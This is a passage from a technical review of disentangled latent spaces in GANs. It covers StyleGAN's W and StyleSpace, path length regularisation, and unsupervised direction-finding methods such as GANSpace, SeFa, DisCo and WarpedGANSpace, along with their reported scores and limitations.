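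To encourage this separation, they generated 90% of the training images from two codes, switching from one to the other at a random layer. Compared with training without mixing, this lowered the FID from 8.22 to 5.11 when test images were also generated from two codes. But the PPL in W rose from 200.5 to 234.0, and separability worsened slightly, from 3.54 to 3.79. Karras and colleagues suggest that mixing makes it harder for W to encode factors that span several scales. Age would be an example, since it changes both the shape of a face and the texture of its skin.

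After the network reached full resolution, the FID kept falling slowly with further training, while the path lengths slowly rose. Karras and colleagues took this to mean that the images improved as the code became more entangled, and they left open whether this tradeoff is unavoidable.

Leaving parts of W empty causes another problem, because straight paths can cross them. In the earlier example where no face has both masculinity and hair length above 0.5, the line from a feminine face with very long hair (0.2, 1.0) to a masculine one with shorter hair (1.0, 0.4) has its midpoint at (0.6, 0.7), inside the empty region. The effect appears in the ablation table, where the traditional generator with a mapping network had a PPL in W of 324.5 along whole paths but 212.2 at their ends. In Z, where every point on the path is a normal input, the two figures were nearly the same.

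A common remedy is to pull each code towards the average code w̄, replacing w with w̄ + ψ(w − w̄) for some ψ below 1. This truncation keeps the codes in well-trained regions, but it reduces the variety of the faces.

### Path length regularisation

In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced StyleGAN2 and added a penalty on the shape of W, mainly to improve image quality. They compared two generators of cat pictures that had the same FID, 8.53, but PPLs of 924 and 387. The one with the lower PPL more often produced images that looked like cats. They suspect that, because the discriminator penalizes bad images, the generator stretches the regions of latent space that give good images and squeezes the bad ones into small regions where the image changes rapidly.

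Minimising the PPL directly would reward a generator that always returns the same picture. The new penalty instead asks that a step of fixed size in W change the image by a fixed, non-zero amount:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,\; y \sim N(0,I)}\left(\left\|J_w^T y\right\|_2 - a\right)^2$$

J_w is the Jacobian of the image layers g at the code w, and y is an image of random noise. The value a is a running average of the lengths ‖J_wᵀy‖, so the overall scale adjusts during training. Training doesn't require the full Jacobian, because J_wᵀy equals the gradient of g(w)·y with respect to w, which one backward pass can compute.

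Karras and colleagues show that in high dimensions the penalty is lowest when the Jacobian is orthogonal up to a scale that is the same everywhere. A random y projected onto the 512 directions of W has a length close to √512, about 22.6, with little variation. ‖J_wᵀy‖ is therefore nearly constant if all of the Jacobian's singular values (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions) are equal. Straight lines in W would then give the shortest morphs between two images.

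This is a weaker condition for disentanglement than OroJaR's. Rotating W leaves every length ‖J_wᵀy‖ unchanged, so the penalty cannot favour one set of axes over another, whatever the strengths of the factors. It also pushes only weakly towards equal stretching. If half of the 512 singular values were twice as large as the others, ‖J_wᵀy‖ would vary by about 3.6% at a given code, against 3.1% if all were equal. A code at which the image changes 10% faster than average adds nearly 30 times as much to the loss as that difference does. The penalty therefore mostly evens out how fast the image changes from place to place in W. Karras and colleagues found that the singular values did move closer together, but the Jacobian did not become orthogonal.

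They measured the effect on faces and on photographs of cars, using the PPL at path ends without cropping the images, so the values are not comparable with those in the table above:

| Change | Faces: FID | Faces: PPL | Cars: FID | Cars: PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 3.27 | 1484.5 |
| New normalisation, penalties computed less often | 4.38 | 158.0 | 2.83 | 981.6 |
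| Path length regularisation added | 4.34 | 122.5 | 3.43 | 651.2 |
| Final StyleGAN2 | 2.84 | 145.0 | 2.32 | 415.5 |

The penalty shortened the paths on both datasets. It did not worsen the FID for faces, but it did for cars, which vary more. For cars, the new normalisation shortened the paths by more than the penalty did. Enlarging the networks in the last step improved the FID on faces but lengthened the paths again, from 124.5 to 145.0.

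The smoother generator was also easier to invert. Karras and colleagues could find a code in W that reproduced almost any image StyleGAN2 had generated. Reconstructions of real photographs still differed clearly from the originals, which limits the editing of real portraits.

### One coordinate per feature map

The outputs of the affine transformations form a third space. In StyleGAN2 a style has only a scale s_i for each feature map and no bias. The scale multiplies the weights of the convolution that takes the map as input. Wu and colleagues combined the scales from every layer into one vector and called the space of such vectors StyleSpace, or S. For images of 1024 × 1024 pixels it has 9,088 coordinates, or channels, of which 6,048 apply to feature maps and 3,040 to the small blocks that convert feature maps to colours.

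The architecture fixes the axes of S but not those of W, which matters for axis-aligned disentanglement. A coordinate of w feeds into all the styles of a layer through a matrix, and the network can absorb a rotation of w by changing that matrix. Each channel of S multiplies one particular feature map. If feature maps come to represent nameable things, single channels will control those things.

Wu and colleagues compared the spaces by generating 500,000 faces, labelling them with 40 attribute classifiers, and keeping the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common. They used only the top and bottom 2% of faces for each attribute and computed the three DCI scores, which have a maximum of 1. A second test included W+, an extended space in which each layer receives its own w. For this test they built every image from 18 unrelated codes, which made the faces less natural and left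 only 25 usable attributes, so scores from the two tests are not comparable.

| Test | Space | Coordinates | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| First | W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| First | S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Second | W+ | 9,216 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Second | S | 9,088 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

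The improvement from Z to W is good evidence that the mapping network helps, since both spaces have 512 coordinates. S's lead over W is less certain. Joshi and colleagues showed that DCI can rise when a code has many more coordinates than factors, and S has 293 times as many coordinates as the test had attributes. They also advised using at least ten images per coordinate, while Wu and colleagues had about one, with roughly 10,000 training images per attribute for 9,088 coordinates. The second test compared S with W+, which is about the same size. S still led by 0.09 for disentanglement and 0.17 for completeness, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than the first test suggests.

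### Finding the channels

Wu and colleagues first looked for channels that act on one part of the picture. For 1,000 random styles, they computed how strongly each channel changes each part of the image, reduced to a grid of 32 × 32. They kept the most affected cells and compared them with a segmentation network's outline of the hair, mouth, clothes and so on:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\text{cells that the channel changes most} \,\cap\, \text{region}|}{|\text{region}|^2}$$

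The method keeps as many cells as the region contains. Squaring the region's size favours small regions, where a close match is less likely to occur by chance. A channel counts as local if one region has the highest overlap in most of the images and no other region does so more than half as often.

On faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels (31%) passed the locality test, compared with 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms. None of the channels in the colour blocks was local. Separate local channels controlled the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. A local channel could still change two things in the same place, such as the colour and style of the hair, so Wu and colleagues inspected the most local ones by eye. They judged that between four and ten of the top ten channels in each region of the face made a meaningful change.

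The second search starts from an attribute, such as grey hair. It averages the styles of example images with that attribute and subtracts the average over all images. The candidates are the channels that deviate strongly and consistently from the overall average. For three test attributes, 20 examples were enough to put a correct channel among the top five more than 92% of the time, when the search covered only channels local to the right region. The boundary method of Shen, Gu and colleagues uses about 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples for each attribute.

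Wu and colleagues also compared the side effects of editing gender, grey hair and lipstick. They edited each face until a classifier's output for the target attribute had changed by a set amount, then averaged the changes in the classifier outputs for all the other attributes. Editing single channels had smaller side effects than the boundary method and GANSpace, which uses principal components of W, for all three attributes and at every edit strength. They note in the supplement that such classifiers can, for example, miss lipstick on a man because the training data contained few men wearing it. Measuring changes in the output rather than yes-or-no answers reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

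### What stayed mixed

Wu and colleagues dropped the CelebA attributes that were rare, subjective or neutral, then searched for a single channel for each of the remaining 26 of 40. They found channels for 16, though the one for earrings also changes gender. The ten without a channel include big lips, high cheekbones, chubbiness and youth. They connect these failures to correlations in the photographs, in which high cheekbones go with smiling, big lips with skin colour, and bags under the eyes with eye size.

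Two of the ten were failures of the search, not of the space, since the first method had already found channels for arched and for bushy eyebrows. Youth is different. S has separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, all of which vary with age, but none for age as a whole, so a user has to change several channels at once to make someone look older. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether age is one factor or several.

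These controls are easiest to use on generated faces, because editing a photograph requires first finding a code that reproduces it. Wu and colleagues reproduced photographs most accurately by searching in S, less accurately in W+ and least accurately in W. But edits to the results looked most natural in W, less natural in W+ and least natural in S. With more freedom, the search finds codes that the mapping network would never produce and that the generator has not learned to turn into images. As a compromise, they trained an encoder to predict a code in S and refined its output with 50 steps of search instead of several thousand.

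*Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) tests how well encoders for W, W+, S and a space of feature maps swap attributes such as glasses between photographs. An encoder for W+ separated the attributes best overall, ahead of the encoders for S, so the spaces' ranking by DCI score may not hold when an encoder has to produce the codes.

### A strong GAN without a mapping network

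For several years it was unclear whether good GAN images required this machinery. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3GAN, which removes the mapping network, style injection, noise inputs, style mixing and path length regularisation. It feeds a 64-dimensional z into a conventional generator and relies on a more stable loss and modern convolutional layers.

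Removing these parts and several training tricks from StyleGAN2 raised the FID on 256 × 256 face images from 7.52 to 12.46 in short training runs. Because they were all removed together, the mapping network's contribution to that increase is unknown. R3GAN's new loss then lowered the FID to 11.65, and its new layers lowered it to 7.05. Trained to convergence, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

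The mapping network is therefore not necessary for image quality. Huang and colleagues did not measure the latent space, and nobody appears to have done so since. They warn that R3GAN lacks features for disentangled synthesis and is not suitable as it stands for image editing. The independence argument applies to R3GAN's z as to any GAN with independent inputs, so correlated features must share coordinates there. A less entangled code might exist in its early layers, but that needs testing.

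### Tests on other kinds of image

Recent uses of W and S go beyond portraits. For example, *Parameterization method of reservoir properties for ensemble-based data assimilation* (2026) uses codes in W to represent underground rock formations when fitting models of fluid flow.

The benefit of W depends on how a user moves through it. *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) edits iris images by following a gradient towards a target attribute. Edits in Z and W did not differ significantly in image quality or in how well they preserved the iris's identity, although edits in W reached the target faster. A gradient method recalculates its direction as it goes, so it can follow a curve and has less need for a space in which factors lie along straight lines.

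*Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues, 2025) applied the StyleSpace search to monkeys. Most photographs of macaques show neutral faces, and a model trained on them reconstructed closed eyes and open mouths badly. The researchers animated still photographs with 16 expressions and movements, then chose training images that lay far apart in the latent space, so that neutral faces no longer dominated. They found separate channels of S that correspond to mouth opening and eye closing only after the training data contained enough examples of these movements.

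Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, when they tested whether a StyleGAN2 trained without labels on pictures of painted objects would separate gloss from painting style. In an existing dataset, each level of gloss came from a different hand-painted sphere, and an early model began to group the images by brushstroke instead of gloss. They therefore made a new set of 10,080 images that used the same strokes at every gloss level and included every combination of gloss level, style, shape, colour and lighting.

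They then measured how much information each of the 16 layers of W+ had about each factor, given the values of the others, and subtracted the amount measured with shuffled labels to correct for chance. Shape and lighting were in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, painting style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15. A linear prediction of gloss from layer 6 had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gloss level. The factors are clearly separated by layer, but each layer has 512 coordinates, and the result does not show that any one of them controls gloss. The dataset also contains every combination of factors equally often, so it lacks the correlations that make photographs hard to disentangle.

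### Carrying the controls into diffusion models

Diffusion models reproduce photographs more faithfully than GANs but have no ready-made controls like the channels of StyleGAN's S space. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues trained a small add-on network that feeds the middle layers of their W+ codes into the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL. A slider then changes the gloss gradually while a text prompt sets the other features. When 21 people ranked seven methods by how well they transferred a painting style, this method had an average rank of 1.88, compared with 3.23 for InstantStyle, which was designed for style transfer.

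Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, transfer individual channels of S. Their target is h-space, the activations in the narrowest layer of the network that removes the noise:

1. An encoder finds a StyleGAN code for a real photograph, and the affine transformations turn it into a code in S.
2. StyleGAN draws two images, one from this code and one with a single channel changed.
3. The researchers add the same noise to the photograph and to both StyleGAN images, and record the h-space activations of all three.
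4. They scale the activations to length 1, which places them on a sphere, and measure the shift along its surface from the unedited StyleGAN image to the edited one. They then move this shift to the photograph's position.
5. A network called the Navigator learns to predict the shift from the change in the channel, the amount of noise and the photograph's activations.

StyleGAN never copies a photograph exactly, so measuring the shift from the photograph to the edited image would count copying errors as part of the edit. Measuring it between StyleGAN's copy and the edited StyleGAN image excludes those errors, and leaving the channel unchanged gives a shift of zero. After training, the diffusion model generates the edited photograph itself, and a single Navigator handles all the channels.

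On FFHQ, GeoNaviDiff had an FID of 26.8, a PPL of 42.4 and a DCI disentanglement score of 0.76. NaviGAN, the GAN editor with the highest DCI in the comparison, had 76.3, 94.3 and 0.60. GeoNaviDiff's much lower FID supports using a diffusion model to generate the images. Its DCI score is harder to interpret, because the comparison covers very different kinds of latent code and GeoNaviDiff's controls come from StyleGAN.

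Since the Navigator trains on StyleGAN's edited images, it also learns any mixing of attributes within a channel. If the channel that adds earrings also makes a face more feminine, the Navigator learns to make both changes. Sun and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing the channels beforehand. They group channels with similar effects, then have a vision-language model or a person look at the traversals and keep the ones with a clear meaning. This discards confusing channels, but it cannot supply a control for an attribute that has no channel of its own, such as youth.

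## Finding directions in a finished generator without labels

Wu and colleagues needed classifiers or example images to find the channel that controls an attribute. Other groups have tried to use neither, searching the latent space of a trained generator for directions that each change one thing in the picture. They leave the generator's weights unchanged, so image quality stays the same, whereas the rewards and penalties added during training often lowered it. A useful direction need not line up with any coordinate, so the aim is direction-level disentanglement.

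Without labels, a search needs another criterion for choosing directions. GANSpace and SeFa select directions that produce large changes. The method of Voynov and Babenko, WarpedGANSpace and DisCo select directions whose effects a neural network can tell apart.

### Directions of largest change

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, applied principal component analysis to StyleGAN's intermediate space, W:

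1. Draw a million random codes z and pass them through the mapping network to get a million codes w.
2. Find the direction along which these codes vary most, which is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on up to 512.
3. Give each component a slider. Setting slider k to x_k replaces w with w + x_k v_k, where v_k is the k-th component.
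4. If the result mixes several features, feed the changed code to only some of the generator's layers.

The computation takes about two minutes on a desktop computer. BigGAN, a GAN trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet, has no W, and its input z varies equally in every direction, so z has no principal components. Härkönen and colleagues instead analysed the output of the first layer, then used linear regression to find the direction in z that corresponds to each component.

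Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, need no samples. Their method, SeFa (semantic factorisation), uses the fact that the first step in most generators is y = Az + b, where A is a matrix of learned weights. Moving the code by α along a direction n gives

$$A(z + \alpha n) + b = y + \alpha A n$$

The change αAn is the same for every starting code. SeFa looks for the direction of length 1 that makes this change as large as possible:

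$$\max_{n}\ \|An\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad n^T n = 1$$

At the maximum, the derivative of nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1) with respect to n is zero, which gives AᵀAn = λn, so n is an eigenvector of AᵀA. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ gives ‖An‖² = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the next best has the second largest, and so on. For StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into a layer's style, and a user can stack the matrices of several layers. The calculation takes less than a second.

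*OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately principal component analysis of the weights, while GANSpace is the same analysis of the codes. The two methods find the same directions for a single first layer with a Gaussian input, because the variance of y then comes entirely from A. SeFa's directions also have perpendicular effects on y, and OroJaR trains a generator to have this property across several layers.

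### Why a large change can be a mixed one

When features are correlated, SeFa can miss the directions that change only one of them. In the earlier example, femininity = z₁ and hair length = 0.84z₁ + 0.54z₂. Suppose each feature changes its own part of y equally strongly. SeFa's top direction is then (0.96, 0.28), which raises both features by 0.96 and has an eigenvalue of 1.84. Along a direction that changes only one feature, ‖An‖² is just 0.29, so SeFa does not select it. Requiring perpendicular directions makes this worse, because the two single-feature directions have a cosine similarity of −0.84 and no perpendicular set can contain both. For this kind of reason, *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) chose the method of Voynov and Babenko, which does not require perpendicular directions.

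The components also depend on how training happened to arrange W, and an invertible matrix can remix W without changing any image. Suppose hair length and pose are independent coordinates of w with variances of 4 and 1. Each is then a principal component. If the second coordinate instead stored pose plus hair length, moving one unit along the second component would change hair length by 0.75 and pose by −1.41. StyleGAN2's path length regularisation reduces the freedom to remix W in this way.

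Small features are also a problem. Glasses account for little of the variance because they cover few pixels and most faces lack them, but people would still count them as a factor.

Härkönen and colleagues judged their directions by eye. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first principal component changed gender fairly cleanly, but the second mixed gender with head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first three layers left a nearly pure rotation. With a generator of cats, they held the first eight components fixed and randomised the other 504, which changed the cat's appearance and background but roughly preserved its pose and the camera angle. Holding eight random directions fixed instead gave no such split. The method's edits tended to be slightly more entangled than those of methods that use labels. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *GANSpace* (2020), some reviewers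 doubted that principal components were the right directions to look for, but the conference accepted the paper because the method worked in practice.

Härkönen and colleagues also measured how the million codes are distributed in W. Each component had a single-peaked, nearly Gaussian distribution, although the mapping network could have arranged the codes in any shape, such as one with a separate cluster for faces with glasses. The components were also almost independent. Any two shared at most 0.3 bits of information, while each had 6.9 to 8.7 bits of entropy. Sex and hair length share 0.30 bits in the earlier example, so if two components share less than that, one cannot control sex while the other controls hair length.

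Shen and Zhou tested SeFa by moving 2,000 generated faces along each direction and measuring how an attribute classifier's scores changed. On a ProGAN trained on celebrity faces, SeFa's pose direction raised the pose score by 0.51, almost as much as the 0.53 for Shen, Gu and colleagues' classifier-based direction. But SeFa found no direction for glasses. The closest match was its gender direction, which raised the gender score by 0.55, age by 0.46 and glasses by only 0.09. Even the classifier-based direction for glasses raised the gender score (0.37) more than the glasses score (0.24).

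In a comparison on StyleGAN faces, people judged in 59% of cases that SeFa changed the chosen attribute better than GANSpace did. SeFa also had a higher classifier score, 0.38 against 0.33 for GANSpace.

### Directions that a network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, learn the directions by training:

1. Start with a matrix A whose K columns are candidate directions.
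2. Draw a random code z, a column a_k and a step size ε between −6 and 6, and generate the images G(z) and G(z + εa_k).
3. Show both images to a second network, the reconstructor, which guesses k and ε.
4. Adjust both the reconstructor and the directions to make the guesses better.

The training loss is

$$\min_{A,R}\ \mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{cl}(k,\hat{k}) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}|\big]$$

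where R is the reconstructor, the hats mark its guesses, and L_cl is the usual classification loss. Without the second term, the method sometimes learned a direction that turned every image into the same one, which is easy to recognise but useless. Voynov and Babenko also fix the length of each column at 1, because otherwise the columns grow until they have the same effect.

The loss resembles Zhu and colleagues' variation predictability reward, except that training changes the directions and keeps the generator fixed. It has the same weakness, because the reconstructor can also learn to recognise directions that each mix several factors in a consistent way.

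Eleven assessors with backgrounds in machine learning or computer vision looked at traversals from ten random codes per direction. They accepted a direction as interpretable if it had a consistent effect and changed a single factor that was easy to name. The table shows the reconstructor's accuracy and the share of directions the assessors accepted. Coordinate directions are the axes of the generator's input space.

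| Images | Accuracy, random directions | Accuracy, learned | Accepted, random | Accepted, coordinates | Accepted, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet (BigGAN) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Learned directions were always easier to tell apart, but this did not make them interpretable. The reconstructor recognised the anime directions 99% of the time, yet the assessors accepted only about a quarter of them. Assessors accepted learned directions barely more often than random ones on celebrity faces, and barely more often than the generator's own coordinates on BigGAN. In BigGAN, 84% of the accepted random directions were zooms, while the learned ones included background blur and background removal. Voynov and Babenko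 used background removal to make training data for a network that separates objects from their surroundings.

The reconstructor's accuracy can fall as the share of interpretable directions rises. With 15 directions in BigGAN, accuracy was 0.99 and the assessors accepted 30% of the directions. With 120, accuracy fell to 0.85 and acceptance rose to 69%. Voynov and Babenko explain that a few directions are so easy to tell apart that the loss does little to make each one simple. On digits, however, acceptance changed little between 16 directions (50%) and 128 (46%), so more directions do not always help.

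### Curved paths

All of these methods use the same straight direction from every starting code. Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021), in *WarpedGANSpace*, let the direction vary. For each path they learn a function f over the latent space, built from Gaussian bumps:

$$f(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\gamma_i \|z - s_i\|^2\right)$$

The bumps come in pairs, a hill and a dip, with centres s_i, heights α_i of opposite sign and the same γ. The path from any code follows the uphill direction:

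1. Compute the gradient ∇f(z), which points uphill.
2. Move a short distance along it, z + ε∇f(z)/‖∇f(z)‖.
3. Repeat from the new position, where the gradient may point another way.

WarpedGANSpace trains the bumps with Voynov and Babenko's loss, so it also favours paths with distinguishable effects. If γ is very small, the bumps are so wide that uphill is the same direction everywhere, and the path is a straight line. Voynov and Babenko's directions are therefore a special case. A curved path can in principle separate factors that no straight direction separates, such as those in the earlier toy code with pose = z₂ + z₁².

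The reconstructor's accuracy rose from 88% to 98.4% on digits, from 85% to 92.6% on BigGAN and from 90% to 99.3% on a ProGAN of celebrity faces. The loss directly rewards this accuracy, so the gain shows that curved paths are easier to tell apart but not that they change fewer factors. In a more informative test on ProGAN faces, Tzelepis and colleagues used classifiers to track identity, head rotation, head tilt, smile, skin colour and hair along each path, and picked the path most correlated with each attribute. They scaled each chosen path's six correlations to add up to 1. The first three columns below show the share belonging to the intended attribute, and the others show how far that attribute changed over paths of equal length. "Straight" means Voynov and Babenko's directions.

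| Attribute | Share, curved | Share, straight | Share, GANSpace | Range, curved | Range, straight | Range, GANSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head rotation | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 43.7° | 18.9° | 17.7° |
| Head tilt | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 22.5° | 8.3° | 7.5° |
| Smile | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Skin colour | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Hair | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

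Curved paths turned the head more than twice as far and were generally somewhat purer, though they did worse on skin colour. All three methods still mixed attributes considerably. Along the curved path for head rotation, similarity to the original person accounted for a larger share (0.52) than rotation did. Some of that may be because the face-recognition network can match turned heads less reliably, but the table does not show how much is a real change of identity.

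### A comparison on known factors

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, introduced DisCo (disentanglement via contrast), which learns directions together with an encoder:

1. Generate an image before and after a step along one of 64 candidate directions.
2. Encode both images as 32 numbers and take the absolute difference between the two encodings.
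3. Train the encoder and the directions so that steps along the same direction give similar differences and steps along different directions give dissimilar ones.
4. Penalise differences that spread over many of the 32 numbers, so that each direction tends to affect only one.

They compared the methods on StyleGAN2 models trained on artificial datasets, where the true factors are known. The older methods supply only directions, so the researchers trained an extra encoder on each method's top ten directions. Each score below averages 25 runs. The MPI3D dataset shows a robot arm. The last row is for a VAE trained from the start to separate factors.

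| Method | Shapes3D: MIG | Shapes3D: DCI | Shapes3D: FactorVAE score | MPI3D: MIG | MPI3D: DCI | MPI3D: FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| SeFa | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| DisCo | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| FactorVAE | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

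DisCo has the best MIG on both datasets, but SeFa, which involves no training of its own, has the better FactorVAE score on both and the better DCI on MPI3D. SeFa also has a slightly better FactorVAE score on the third dataset, rendered cars (0.87 to 0.86). Much of DisCo's lead in MIG comes from the penalty in step 4. In one test on Shapes3D, dropping it cut MIG from 0.55 to 0.13 but DCI only from 0.73 to 0.68. MIG is higher when the encoder stores each factor in one number, so the penalty raises MIG even if the directions are no purer. The scores therefore depend on both the directions and the encoder.

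Ren and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees a disentangled result, but they offer two reasons why DisCo tends to avoid directions that mix factors. First, they argue that a small encoder cannot easily separate a direction that changes factor A from one that changes both A and B. Second, they observe that the speed at which a factor changes varies across the latent space, so a straight direction that changes two factors will change A more in one region and B more in another.

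To test the second reason, they held mixed directions fixed on Shapes3D and trained the encoder until the loss stopped falling, at 0.73. When they then trained the directions too, the loss fell to 0.53, about the same as for separated directions (0.55). The evidence for the first reason is weaker. With a much larger encoder, MIG fell from 0.56 to 0.03, but the loss was also higher (0.73 against 0.55). A more capable network should have fitted the mixture with a low loss, so the larger encoder may have trained badly.

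The factors in Shapes3D are independent, so results on it don't show how DisCo handles correlated features. Ren and colleagues also tested DisCo on a StyleGAN2 trained on face photographs, using a score that combines how well an edit changes the intended attribute with how little else it changes. DisCo averaged 0.59 over four attributes, compared with 0.55 for Voynov and Babenko's method, 0.53 for SeFa and 0.52 for GANSpace. On age, however, Voynov and Babenko's method scored 0.63 and DisCo 0.52.

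### Who names the directions

None of these algorithms names the directions it finds. Someone has to look at the traversals and decide that a direction means "smile", often after adjusting it. With GANSpace, a user picks a component and a range of consecutive layers to apply it to. The hair colour edit, for example, is the eleventh component applied to layers 7 and 8. StyleGAN2's face generator has 512 components and 18 layers, which allow 171 layer ranges and so 87,552 possible edits, not counting combinations. Härkönen and colleagues found their edits with their own exploration software, so their examples show that good directions exist but not how many poor ones a user must reject.

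Shen and Zhou asked ten people to count how many of SeFa's top 50 directions obviously changed the picture and how many had a clear meaning. For the first two layers, which mostly control pose and layout, both counts were between 9 and 15 on all five datasets. For the top layers, the two counts differed by as many as 21, so either visible changes there often had no clear meaning or the annotators disagreed about what counted.

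Attempts to replace human judgement have had limited success. For their automatic measure, Voynov and Babenko train a classifier to tell images moved one way along a direction from images moved the other way, use it to label real photographs, train a second classifier on those labels, and test the second classifier on the generated images. If the direction matches a natural factor, the second classifier should still be able to tell the generated images apart. For BigGAN, learned and random directions both scored 0.71, although the assessors had accepted 69% of the learned ones and 19% of the random ones. Tzelepis and colleagues' classifiers can name paths automatically, but only for attributes that are already labelled, which gives up the main advantage of searching without labels. GeoNaviDiff, from 2026, still relies on a person or a vision-language model to choose its channels.

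*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still presents GANSpace as a way to control a GAN and get more varied images from it. Any extra variety is limited to images the generator can already produce. Härkönen and colleagues found that a make-up direction had little or no effect on male faces, and that making a car look sportier also put it on an open road. They attribute such links to the training photographs.

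### Whether one direction works everywhere

A slider is most useful if it does the same thing to every image. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, proposed a score, Distortion, to estimate how far this is possible in a given latent space before anyone searches it. They applied it to each of the eight layers of StyleGAN's mapping network, the last of which outputs W:

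1. At a random code z, compute the Jacobian of the mapping network up to the chosen layer. Its singular vectors give the directions in which that layer's output moves when z moves, ordered from strongest to weakest.
2. Keep the k directions that a statistical test distinguishes from noise. In W, the 150th direction is only about 0.5% as strong as the first.
3. Do the same at a second code, and compare the two sets of directions through the k angles θ_i between the subspaces they span:

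$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i^2}$$

4. Average d over pairs of random codes to get I_rand, and over pairs of codes only 0.1 apart to get I_local. Distortion is I_rand / I_local.

The distance d is 0 when the two subspaces are the same and π/2, about 1.57, when they are perpendicular. If one direction controls an attribute throughout the space, it should be among the main directions at every code, so the subspaces would overlap and Distortion would be low.

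In every StyleGAN model that Choi and colleagues tested, the last two layers had the lowest Distortion. In StyleGAN2 trained on faces, layer 7 had slightly lower Distortion than W, and layer 3 had the highest. When they moved faces along combinations of the first two GANSpace components, they saw flaws at the extremes in layer 3 and in W, but not in layer 7. This suggests that layer 7 could be better than W for finding straight directions.

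Distortion also correlated with two other measures across the layers of the mapping network. The first was the gap between the FID after moving along GANSpace's first component and the FID after moving along the strongest local direction, which changes from code to code. Its correlation with Distortion was 0.98 for cats and 0.81 and 0.70 for two face models. The second was DCI, with correlations of −0.74, −0.91 and −0.57 on three face models. These correlations are encouraging, but each rests on very few points because a mapping network has only eight layers.

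A low Distortion score does not mean that the directions separate factors. Choi and colleagues point out that Distortion compares whole subspaces, while DCI depends on the particular directions chosen within them. If the main directions span the same plane everywhere in a space, the space has no inconsistency, even if every obvious direction in that plane changes both hair length and pose. They suggest this is why Distortion and DCI correlate more weakly in StyleGAN2, where the layers with low Distortion had widely varying DCI.

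Distortion also uses only the mapping network, so it does not measure how the image layers use a code. The same step in W can have different effects on different pictures. The wrinkle direction that Härkönen and colleagues found aged adult faces but barely changed a child's. In BigGAN, a direction that made pictures bluer suggested winter in some categories and night in others.

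## What labels and built-in structure add

Someone searching a trained generator without labels cannot choose which attributes the search will find. SeFa, for example, found no direction for glasses. With labels, a developer can choose an attribute first, then either search for its direction after training or train the generator so that a chosen code controls it. A developer can also reserve some coordinates for one part of the picture, such as the eyes. The impossibility theorem implies that a method needs outside information or built-in preferences of this kind, but it does not establish how much is enough.

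### Fitting a direction to labelled faces

Shen and colleagues used InterFaceGAN to add glasses to generated faces. They took the faces that the classifier had rated most confidently and fitted each attribute's boundary to 70% of them. On the other 30%, the boundaries agreed with the classifier for 96% to 100% of faces. When they added the ambiguous faces they had left out, agreement fell to between 75% (age) and 90% (pose).

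The method assumes that an attribute's score is proportional to the code's signed distance from the boundary, so s₁ = λ₁n₁ᵀz and s₂ = λ₂n₂ᵀz for two attributes whose editing directions, n₁ and n₂, have length 1. Because the coordinates of z are independent with variance 1, the scores' covariance is λ₁λ₂n₁ᵀn₂, and dividing by their standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(s_1, s_2) = n_1^T n_2$$

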